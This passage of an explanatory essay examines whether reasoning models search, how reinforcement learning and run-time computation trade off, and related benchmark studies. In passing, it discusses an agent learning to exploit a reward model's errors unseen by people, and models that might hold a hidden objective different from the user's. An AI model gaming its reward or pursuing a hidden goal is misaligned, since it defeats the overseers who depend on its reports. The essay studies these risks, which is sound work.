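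One critic replied that developers can train written reasoning towards the same goal by sampling many chains of thought and reinforcing those after which the model gives the known good answer a high probability. The writer answered that this would probably need more examples, because each chain yields only a single score. Another critic disputed that easier training implies better alignment. This critic argued that two methods with the same objective differ in safety only if one tends to find more benign solutions, and that the writer had given no reason to expect this of neuralese. A further objection was that developers can inspect and influence the chain of thought, even though it is only part of the process that produces an answer.

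The writer also acknowledged a difficulty with open-ended tasks. If thousands of stories would be good responses to a prompt, a model that develops one idea will almost never match the story in the training data, so training does little to encourage it to develop any idea carefully. And an agent that acts over many steps would probably still need reinforcement learning, with a reward model wherever no exact test exists. The agent could still learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and people would have no written reasoning in which to notice this.

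## Whether reasoning models search

A model that writes "wait, let me try another way" may be searching, or it may be repeating a phrase that often came before correct answers in training. The warnings about learned optimizers apply most directly to a model that searches.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once, and a model writes:

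1. 8 + 8 = 16, so 4 and 7 have to make another 8.
2. 4 + 7 = 11, 7 − 4 = 3 and 4 × 7 = 28. None of these is 8.
3. Adding the eights doesn't work. Divide them instead: 8 ÷ 8 = 1.
4. 7 − 1 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24.

A search has to generate alternatives, and this trace contains two ways of combining the eights and three ways of combining 4 and 7. If the model had written only "(7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24", the text would show no sign of a search, though one might have taken place inside the network.

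The model's evaluation of the alternatives must also affect what it does next. In line 2, the model compares three results with 8 and moves on when none matches. Changing the 7 to a 12 would test whether the comparison matters. Then 12 − 4 = 8, so a model that uses its comparisons should stop at 8 + 8 + 12 − 4 = 24. A model that still goes on to divide the eights is following a fixed sequence of steps regardless of the results.

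A searching model also abandons dead ends. After line 3, this one never uses 16 again. It also goes back the right distance. No combination of 16, 4 and 7 gives 24, so trying 7 ÷ 4 next would have been a waste. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) notes that going back one step is not enough when a whole branch is wrong, while going back too far throws away useful progress.

Finally, the process has to work on new problems, and this puzzle or its solution may have been in the training data. Puzzles with a different target, or with an invented operation in place of division, would be a better test.

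### Learning to back out of a dead end

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack even if the reward depends only on the result and the number of steps. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove this for a simple maze. A single link leads from the start to a fork with *W* branches. Each branch passes through *K* "diamonds" and ends in a leaf. A diamond is a pair of points joined by *L* parallel links. One leaf is the target. The model chooses each move based only on the last link it crossed and the direction it was going.

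One model learns from shortest paths to the target. It becomes perfect at moving forward, but its examples never show a return from a wrong branch, so on the way back it still chooses at random, as it did before this training. After recrossing a diamond, it can take one link towards the fork or any of *L* links back into the diamond. With *L* = 5, it turns around five times out of six and then goes all the way to the dead end again.

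The other model is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every step. Going back and forth lowers its reward, so it learns to keep moving in the same direction. It goes to the end of a branch and, if the target isn't there, straight back to the fork.

The expected time to find the target is of order

$$W L^{K} \;\text{ after training on shortest paths,} \qquad W K \;\text{ after reinforcement learning.}$$

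With three branches of three diamonds each and *L* = 5, the recurrence in the proof gives an average of about 3,200 steps for the model trained on shortest paths and 36 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. With four diamonds per branch, the averages are about 23,000 and 46. Each further diamond per branch multiplies the larger number by about 7.2, somewhat more than the factor of 5 in the formula. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 diamonds, the model trained by reinforcement learning settled at 900 steps.

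Wei and Kim show that a model trained on the other model's full traces, including dead ends, also needs only time of order *WK*, so reinforcement learning isn't the only way to get this result. But the training has to include retreats. This fits experiments with language models from before o1, in which training only on successful attempts kept the models from learning to backtrack, according to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026). A simple program can make up for much of the missing skill in a model trained on shortest paths. By stopping the model from crossing the same link twice in the same direction, it reduces the time to order *WKL*.

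The maze doesn't require the model to evaluate its own progress. The model's moves don't depend on the target, and an outside checker ends the run when the model reaches the target. Dead ends are also obvious, because the model can only go back. In arithmetic or programming, a model has to work out for itself that a line of reasoning has failed, and then decide which step was wrong.

### When earlier failures help

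Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when it helps a model to keep its failed attempts in view, as a single long chain of thought does. In their theory, the model reflects on each failed attempt and marks one step as wrong, which makes that step less likely in later attempts:

$$\ell(a \mid h, C) = \ell_0(a \mid h) - \eta\, n(h, a; C)$$

Here ℓ₀ is the model's original score for taking step *a* after the partial solution *h*, and *n* is the number of times the text so far, *C*, has marked that step as wrong. Scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so each mark multiplies the step's weight by e^(−η). The best η depends on how reliable the marks are. If they are right three times out of four, the best η is log 3, and each mark divides the weight by three.

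Whether this helps depends on how early in the solution the marks fall. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps with two options at each. Marking the last step of a failed attempt rules out one of about a trillion complete paths, but marking a wrong first step rules out half of them. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model finds the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. The success rate of independent attempts can shrink exponentially with length. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, for example, only about one in 7,500 independent attempts gets all 40 steps right.

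If the model finds only late mistakes, its memory is useless. Suppose it marks wrong steps only in the second half of a solution until none are left there. Its chance of starting correctly then stays the same for the first 2^(*n*/2) attempts, where *n* is the number of steps, or about a million attempts for 40 steps. In the puzzle above, line 3 correctly places the mistake in line 1. A model that found only late mistakes would mark 4 × 7 = 28 as the mistake and keep looking for an 8.

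The theory assumes that the model never resumes from a partial solution it has already marked as wrong. Real models do, and Wolf and colleagues found that the resulting loops caused many failures.

They also looked for signs of this kind of search in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They cut its solutions to AIME problems about every 1,000 tokens, let it continue from each cut, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In failed chains, this rate stayed low and fluctuated. In successful chains, it generally rose, with some reversals. A successful chain has to end with a high rate, so the rise alone is weak evidence of search. The changes at points of self-correction are more informative. Most were small, and some lowered the chance of success, but a few raised it a great deal, which suggests that at least some corrections redirect the reasoning that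 follows.

### Many attempts against one

If reinforcement learning teaches models to search, they should solve problems that they couldn't solve before. The best-known evidence against this comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

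$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^{k}$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. A model can improve at *k* = 1 and get worse at large *k*, as in this invented case with two problems:

| Model | Success rate, easy problem | Success rate, hard problem | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

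Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, the trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

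Several studies support at least part of that conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. Given up to 64 attempts, the base model solved all of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss at large *k* to problems the base model rarely solves, where training commits the model to one approach and drops others that sometimes worked. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that once strategies have specialized, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt. If those losses reach the hardest prompts, the base model must overtake the trained one at some *k*.

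The strongest counterexample is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by Sun, Cao and colleagues. They turned an old browser game about sorting robots into a programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions also failed, because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, eventually reaching 100% on test puzzles from that family.

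So reinforcement learning can train a model to solve problems well beyond those its base version solves in 128 attempts. It is less clear that the model learned to search, since it may have learned tricks specific to this one family of problems. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

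Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also got past the base models' limits. They found the problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts, gave the model a few worked solutions from a teacher model, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But the use of a teacher makes this a weaker reply to Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger one.

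In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that a base model and its trained version solved nearly the same share of 120 AIME problems when given 256 attempts at each, 61.6% and 61.4% respectively. On a single attempt, the trained version was almost twice as likely to succeed. The hybrid described earlier, in which the base model writes about 96% of the tokens and the trained model writes the rest, solved 67.5%. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Training evidently taught the model useful choices but also made its attempts too similar. In 16 attempts at a problem, the trained model began in about 3 different ways on average, compared with almost 16 for the base model.

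The dispute is less about search than it may seem. Pass@k gives a model credit for one correct answer among 256 even if the model cannot identify it. A model that reaches the same answer at the end of a single chain has also had to choose it over the alternatives it considered. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* separates searching within one chain from covering many solutions across attempts, and training can improve search while harming coverage. Base models also do some searching before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues examined how base models had solved the hardest AIME problems and found long solutions in which the model reconsidered its own work.

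### How systematic the exploration is

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that leading models devote similar shares of their reasoning to planning, exploration and verification. A model can do all three and still search badly. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call an exploration systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution, and every step either leads to a solution or rules something out. This standard is strict, since a single repeated step is enough to fail it.

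They also give a formula for what happens when a model sometimes overlooks a branch. The solutions lie at the end of *d* two-way decisions, *m* of the possible endings are correct, and *q* measures how reliably the model keeps both options in view at each decision. With ample time, its chance of success is

$$p_s = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^{m}$$

For *q* = 0.95, this gives:

| Decisions (*d*) | Success with 1 solution | Success with 20 solutions |
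|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 12% |

When a problem has many solutions, an unsystematic search performs almost perfectly up to 20 decisions, then gets much worse. The formula behind this result treats the solutions as independent, although real ones share branches. It is still reasonable to conclude that a benchmark of short problems cannot distinguish a systematic search from a lucky one.

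Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models, including R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated elements. As the number of orderings grew, all six found a smaller share of them, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. In the game of making 24 from four numbers, Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19. Another model, QwQ-32B, repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. These models generated and evaluated alternatives but did not reliably keep track of what they had tried.

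Each step had to follow a fixed format so that a program could check it, which may have made the tasks harder. The models are from 2025 or earlier. A model with access to tools could write a short program to list the orderings, but that would not help with problems for which no such program exists.

Other tasks require a good choice among many acceptable ones, such as packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, show that success on such tasks is limited by how much a search learns about where the best solution lies. If that solution could equally well be any of *N* candidates, and the search has gathered *I* bits of information about it, then

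$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

A search needs at least 9 bits of information to succeed half the time among a million candidates, and at least 19 among a trillion. Trying more candidates therefore helps little unless each trial also reveals something about the other candidates.

Astorga and colleagues tested whether a model with 3 billion parameters could transfer its training to partly solved problems of this kind. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code barely changed the model's scores. On one set of scheduling problems, it scored 44.3% before training, 44.5% after training on mathematics and 44.6% after training on code. Training on assigning workers to roles raised its scores on all three types of problem tested, including two it had not trained on. These results count against the idea that training on mathematics gives a model a general ability to search,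 at least in small models. They also show that some of the skill can carry over when training requires comparing many acceptable solutions.

Poor proposals can limit a search as much as poor records. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* that repeated attempts by the same model are often near duplicates. They took 1,000 problems that a model with 32 billion parameters had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Another 128 attempts per problem solved 19.0% of them. They then trained a smaller model to list up to ten ideas for each problem, rewarding it when the larger model succeeded with them. Dividing the 128 attempts among these ideas raised the share solved to 39.2%, with no change to the larger model. Evidently, the larger model could carry out more solutions than it proposed on its own.

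### Signs of search inside the network

Zhang and colleagues' fixed rules for inserting "wait", mentioned earlier, give some indication that a trained model writes the word at points that suit its reasoning. Under one rule, the base model wrote "wait" whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model uses the word almost six times per response. Part of the harm may come from interrupting good reasoning.

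A signal that exists before training may determine when the trained model expresses doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's confidence in its next token predicts fairly well where reinforcement learning will change its choices most, but the base model lacks a good choice at those points. This confidence is very different from an estimate of whether a whole line of reasoning will succeed, the kind of estimate AlphaGo Zero's network supplies to its search.

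More direct evidence comes from a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tracked the probability such a model gave to each option of a multiple-choice question as it worked. The model first spread its probability over several options and then came to favour one. In 32% of cases it later switched to another, usually the correct answer, and its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. Replacing the wrong options with implausible ones shortened the exploration phase by 54%, so the model explores less when the alternatives are weaker, as a search should.

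Still, the question supplied the alternatives, so the model did not have to generate any. The probabilities could also shift because evidence builds up gradually, without the model evaluating each option separately. And the results may not apply to models that reason in writing, which have less need to search internally because they can use the text.

### Searching, searching well and having an objective

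By the four criteria above, reasoning models search at least some of the time. They write down alternatives, and they switch between lines of reasoning in ways that change their chance of success. This is true even if the search is a learned habit. The evidence on new problems is weaker, because models transfer their skill more easily to variations on familiar tasks than to problems that need a different approach.

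The models that Lu and colleagues tested often lost track of which branches they had visited, which a textbook search algorithm never does. But a language model can search where no textbook algorithm applies, because it can propose and evaluate steps in ordinary language. In those cases, its results depend mostly on whether it generates the right idea and detects early mistakes.

Neither ability requires the model to have its own objective. In Wei and Kim's maze, the trained model backs out of dead ends efficiently without taking the target into account. In the puzzle at the start of this section, the model judges each step against the number 24, which comes from the prompt. To be a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, a network would itself have to represent a standard and use it to select its outputs. If a model kept judging its options by the same hidden standard when different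 prompts asked for different things, that would be evidence that it had a standard different from the user's. The search experiments described here did not test for this.

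## How much capability comes from run-time computation

One way to measure what run-time computation adds is by how much training it can replace. If a lightly trained model using a lot of run-time computation matches a heavily trained one that answers quickly, the ratio between their budgets shows how much run-time computation substitutes for a given amount of training. The first good estimate came from experiments on a board game, three years before o1.

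### Exchange rates between training and run time

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play the board game Hex, all with a tree search of 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots trained on a 9×9 board and let them search from 1 to 512 positions per move. The same network played much better with a larger search, until the gains levelled off. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

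Jones had expected run-time computation to substitute for training with far less computation. On reflection, he thought the comparison made sense, because a search has to optimize only one case, while training has to optimize over all of them. Hubinger and colleagues based their allocation model on the same difference.

The rate compares multiples, and the quantities being multiplied differ enormously in size. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and 3 × 10¹¹ to write a token. Whether the exchange saves anything therefore depends on how much people use the model. Let *T* be the cost of training, *R* the cost of all later use, and *m* the multiple by which run-time computation must rise to make up for a tenfold cut in training. The cut saves money if

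$$\frac{T}{10} + mR < T + R, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{R}{T} < \frac{0.9}{m-1}$$

At Jones's rate of 15, moving computation from training to run time saves money only if using the model costs less than about 6% as much as training it. Companies with popular chatbots spend more on use than on training, so they save money by training more and making each answer cheaper. For someone with a single hard problem and an existing model, extra run-time computation costs far less than training a better model.

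*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) drew the same conclusion about language models before reasoning models existed. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell versions that were cheap to run, while more capable and more expensive versions of the same models remained possible on a small scale. They examined five techniques, including tree search, chains of thought and repeated sampling. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 usually required increasing run-time compute by somewhat more than a factor of 10. For repeated sampling with a filter, as in the programming system AlphaCode, it required about 32 times as much run-time compute. They thought a millionfold increase at run time could replace a thousandfold increase in training where a program can check the answers with little computation, but few economically valuable tasks meet that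 condition.

A newer estimate, from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), uses reasoning models. He collected public benchmark results, grouped the models by the computation used to train them, and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He reports that cutting training computation by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much computation at run time.

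His token counts imply a lower rate. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the benchmark, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The number of tokens fell by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost the same as Jones's rate for Hex. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the newer figure is based on one score on one benchmark, and the training figures for most closed models are outside estimates.

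Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. A model trained with a tenth of the computation is usually smaller, so it uses less computation per token. If model size is proportional to the square root of training computation, as the standard recipe for efficient training implies, each token takes about a third as much computation. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times the computation, and generating 25 times as many would take about 8 times.

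The gain from extra run-time computation varies by task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model took about nine times as much computation to train. It scored higher on every benchmark that Ruiloba Portilla compared. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, where agents handle customer requests, perhaps because those tasks are easy enough for it to finish with a little more reasoning.

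More run-time tokens can make up for less training, and vice versa, only up to a point. A graph of the combinations of training and tokens that reach a given score is therefore roughly L-shaped, and an exchange rate between the two applies only near the bend.

### Ord's decomposition

These rates concern training as a whole. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on the risks of advanced AI, asked in October 2025 what the new part of training, reinforcement learning, had contributed. It can help a model give better answers at a fixed length or make good use of a longer chain of thought. On a chart that compared a base model with its reasoning version, Ord found that most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, with a modest gain from better answers at a fixed length.

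Whether a gain comes from training or from run-time computation affects its cost. Ord guessed that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. But using 30 times as many tokens makes every answer about 30 times as expensive, for as long as people use the model.

To compare the two more generally, Ord used the pair of graphs with which OpenAI had announced o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME, one against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and the other against the computation spent at run time. OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but the axes were logarithmic, and each seemed to cover a factor of 100. Over that range, run-time computation raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. A factor of 10 was thus worth about 30 points at run time and about 15 in training:

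$$\Delta A \approx 30 \log_{10} c_{\text{run}} \approx 15 \log_{10} c_{\text{RL}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_{\text{RL}} \approx c_{\text{run}}^{\,2}$$

Here Δ*A* is the gain in percentage points and each *c* is the factor by which computation increases. To get the same gain from reinforcement learning as from run-time computation, developers have to square the factor. Tripling run-time computation gives about the same gain as increasing reinforcement learning computation 10 times, and a 100-fold increase at run time matches a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

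Ord checked the slope on a later graph for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. This fits the rule if, as he believed, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer outputs account for much of what reinforcement learning achieves, but finds the evidence for the factor of 10,000 weak. Ord read the slopes off a few points on graphs without numbers, and such slopes depend on details that only OpenAI knows. They also depend on the algorithm: in one comparison on a much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek used for R1. This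 is a serious weakness, because doubling the reinforcement learning slope would make it equal to the run-time slope and reduce the factor from 10,000 to 100.

The gains from training and from run-time computation also can't be cleanly separated. Most of the early improvement required more run-time computation, but that computation would have achieved little without reinforcement learning, which made long chains of thought useful. GPT-4o, which lacked that training, gained only about four points on the AIME from taking a vote among 64 answers.

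### Whether gains from training stalled

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, the initial training on text. In his forecast, Ord assumed that the same improvement would take 1,000 times more run-time computation and therefore, by the squaring rule, a million times more reinforcement learning. He credited the 1,000 to Jones and to Epoch AI, which had published Villalobos and Atkinson's report. That number fits the report's figure for repeated sampling, but Jones's rate gives a much smaller one.

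| Source of the rate | Run-time multiple for 10 times the training | For 100 times the training | Reinforcement learning by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 | 225 | about 51,000 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated sampling | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 | about 630 | about 400,000 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 | about 210 | about 43,000 |

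The last column shows how sensitive the forecast is to its inputs, but even the smallest multiple would be unaffordable once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the training cost. When reinforcement learning cost about 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total by less than a tenth. When the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord therefore expected perhaps one more cheap increase at the other leading companies. He believed pretraining had already stalled, so he expected run-time computation to then be the main way left to improve performance by using more computation.

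Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post pointed out that the strongest models could be among the exceptions. Even so, much of the year's progress evidently did not depend on enormous increases in training computation.

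But training also kept producing better models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than anything else. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A base model makes these predictions without first writing out any reasoning, so longer chains of thought cannot explain the improvement.

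Nothing here refutes Ord's arithmetic, which was about using more computation with much the same methods. His broader expectation that progress would come mostly from longer reasoning at run time has held up less well.

Gains that at first require a lot of run-time computation also become cheaper over time. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability usually falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while Ruiloba Portilla finds a median factor of 73 for running a whole set of benchmarks. One cause is that developers train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, another example of amortization.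 Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the savings, because models trained this way tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

### Larger budgets for the same model

Exchange rates compare different models. A more direct test is to raise one model's token budget and count the additional tasks it solves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in *More compute, more capability* (2026) with agents working on cybersecurity, programming, mathematics, academic questions and health care. The agents could use additional tokens in one long attempt or in several shorter ones. At each budget, AISI measured how many tasks an agent solved, how reliably it solved them, how many tokens it used and how hard a task it could manage.

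| Tasks | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 10 million or more | About 8% of tasks solved only at this level, some only near 50 million |
| A simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours | At least 30 million | No model completed it with less |
| Two software benchmarks | From 1 to 10 million | Scores rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions | From 1 to 5 million | Scores rose by about 22% |
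| HealthBench, a test of medical answers | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain for any model |

The exception in the last row fits the rest of the pattern. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, so additional tokens bring it new information. An agent giving medical advice can't find out whether its answer is right by rereading it. AISI therefore thinks that additional computation helps most where agents can check their work.

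AISI also estimated models' time horizons on the cybersecurity tasks. Here, a model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When the token budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimate for the best current models rose about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

A 14-hour task takes more computation than a 2-hour task because there are more files, commands and results to get through, so completing it shouldn't be read as a model becoming seven times as capable by thinking harder. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from the use of extra computation to make up for a lack of ability. A person paid by the hour costs twice as much for a task that takes twice as long, and Redwood Research expects an AI agent's costs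 to rise in about the same proportion while tasks are well within its ability. Near the limit, each further gain takes more computation than the last.

AISI's data suggest that task length explains a good deal. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever agent produced it. That token count grew roughly as a power of the time a person would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long took about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. (AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, imply a steeper rise, so the exponent is only approximate.) With a low limit, an agent may fail a long task simply because it runs out of tokens.

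Better models also gained more from a larger budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of budgets, and older models gained less. As a result, the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget, and a trend that much steeper would shorten it to about three months. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

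On long tasks, the newer, better-trained models benefited more from a large budget of run-time computation, because training had enabled them to keep making progress for longer. Training and run-time computation are therefore not simple substitutes, and it makes little sense to credit a fixed percentage of a model's capability to run time.

### Compute extrapolation

AISI's results do not show whether the agents were doing anything at 50 million tokens that they had not already practised at that length in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) makes this question precise. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task during reinforcement learning. Additional tokens might improve its answers only up to 100,000, or they might still help at a million. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation, meaning that performance keeps improving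 as run-time computation exceeds the amount the model used per task in training.

The maximum used in training is a poor baseline, since one unusually long attempt would raise it without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore uses a 99th-percentile rule, setting *N* so that 99% of all training computation went to tasks that individually used no more than *N*. Suppose training consisted of 10,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens and one attempt of 10 million. The long attempt accounts for just under 1% of the total, so *N* is 100,000. With two such attempts, *N* would be 10 million. Tillman says that 98% or 99.9% would work about as well, which is true as long as training included very little work above the cutoff.

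He describes extrapolation by two quantities. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope *p* compares the gains beyond *N* with the trend below it:

$$\text{performance}(C) = f(N) + p\,\big[f(C) - f(N)\big]$$

Here *C* is the computation spent on a task and *f* is a curve fitted to the results up to *N*. If *p* is 1, the old trend continues, and if *p* is 0, more computation adds nothing. Suppose a model scores 60% at 100,000 tokens, and up to that point its score has risen 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. The trend predicts 70% at a million tokens. If the model scores 68% there, the slope is 0.8. If it then reaches 72% at 10 million tokens and never improves again, the slope there is 0.6 and the ceiling is 100.

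Compute extrapolation can test whether a model is searching or following a trained routine, because a routine should stop helping at about the reasoning length used in training.

Small models have mostly failed this test. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained models from three families with caps between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and ran their main experiment three times for each of six combinations of model and cap. In all 18 runs, the trained model beat the original near the cap and fell behind it at the largest budget. A Google Gemma model trained with a 1,000-token cap led the original by 10.9 percentage points at that budget but trailed it by 24.8 at 16,000 tokens, where its responses still averaged only about 1,050 tokens.

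This seems to happen because an attempt that hits the token cap before giving an answer gets no reward, however good its reasoning, so training discourages long reasoning in general. When Zavidnyi and colleagues instead made the model answer at the cap and rewarded correct answers, it kept nearly all of its ability to use a large budget, but it no longer improved at the small one. Training on easier problems, where attempts rarely hit the cap, also preserved more of that ability. None of the changes they tried fully preserved both the ability to use a large budget and the improvement at the small one.

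Training a model with a low token cap sometimes lowers its scores very little. One of the models, trained on mathematics with a cap of 8,000 tokens, scored only 1 point below the original on a programming benchmark at a budget of 64,000 tokens. Its responses were less than a quarter as long, so much of the original model's reasoning on those problems had been unnecessary.

All of these models are small, and their caps were far below the original models' usual response lengths. Even so, Tillman thinks o1 and R1 were in a similar position. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the model's maximum response length, which fits his view.

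There are also signs that models can benefit from more computation than they were trained to use. One early reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57% when it was made to continue with "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, although the same trick had no effect on Zavidnyi and colleagues' model. A more promising method, described in *Hermes* (2026), trains a system to delegate parts of a problem to subagents and reason about what they return. In training, the system could create three subagents at a time, and they could not delegate further. After training, it continued to benefit from longer reasoning, more subagents and deeper delegation, each tested separately. The training also improved its performance with two other methods in which a model builds on its own earlier results.

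Tillman believes that the leading companies achieved compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects ceilings and slopes to rise as models get better at managing long contexts and working in teams, which would also complicate safety tests and laws. His account of the leading models is hard to verify because companies do not publish how much computation they spend per task in training, so outsiders cannot calculate *N*. AISI's agents may have been extrapolating at 50 million tokens, or they may have been trained on tasks of that size.

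Ruiloba Portilla's analysis seems to suggest the opposite. On all four benchmarks he studied closely, and for models from every half-year, scores flattened or fell beyond some number of tokens. But we can infer little about extrapolation from his data, for several reasons. He compared the ten best results at each level of token use, so the results at the high end may come from different models than those lower down. A model may write a great deal because it is struggling. He also looked at single runs on questions that a model answers in one go, without the repeated feedback that AISI's agents got from running code. And a benchmark score can flatten because only a few very hard questions remain.

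The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. Either longer training attempts or better extrapolation would explain this. Telling the two apart would require a developer to publish the distribution of computation per task in training and the same model's results at much larger budgets.

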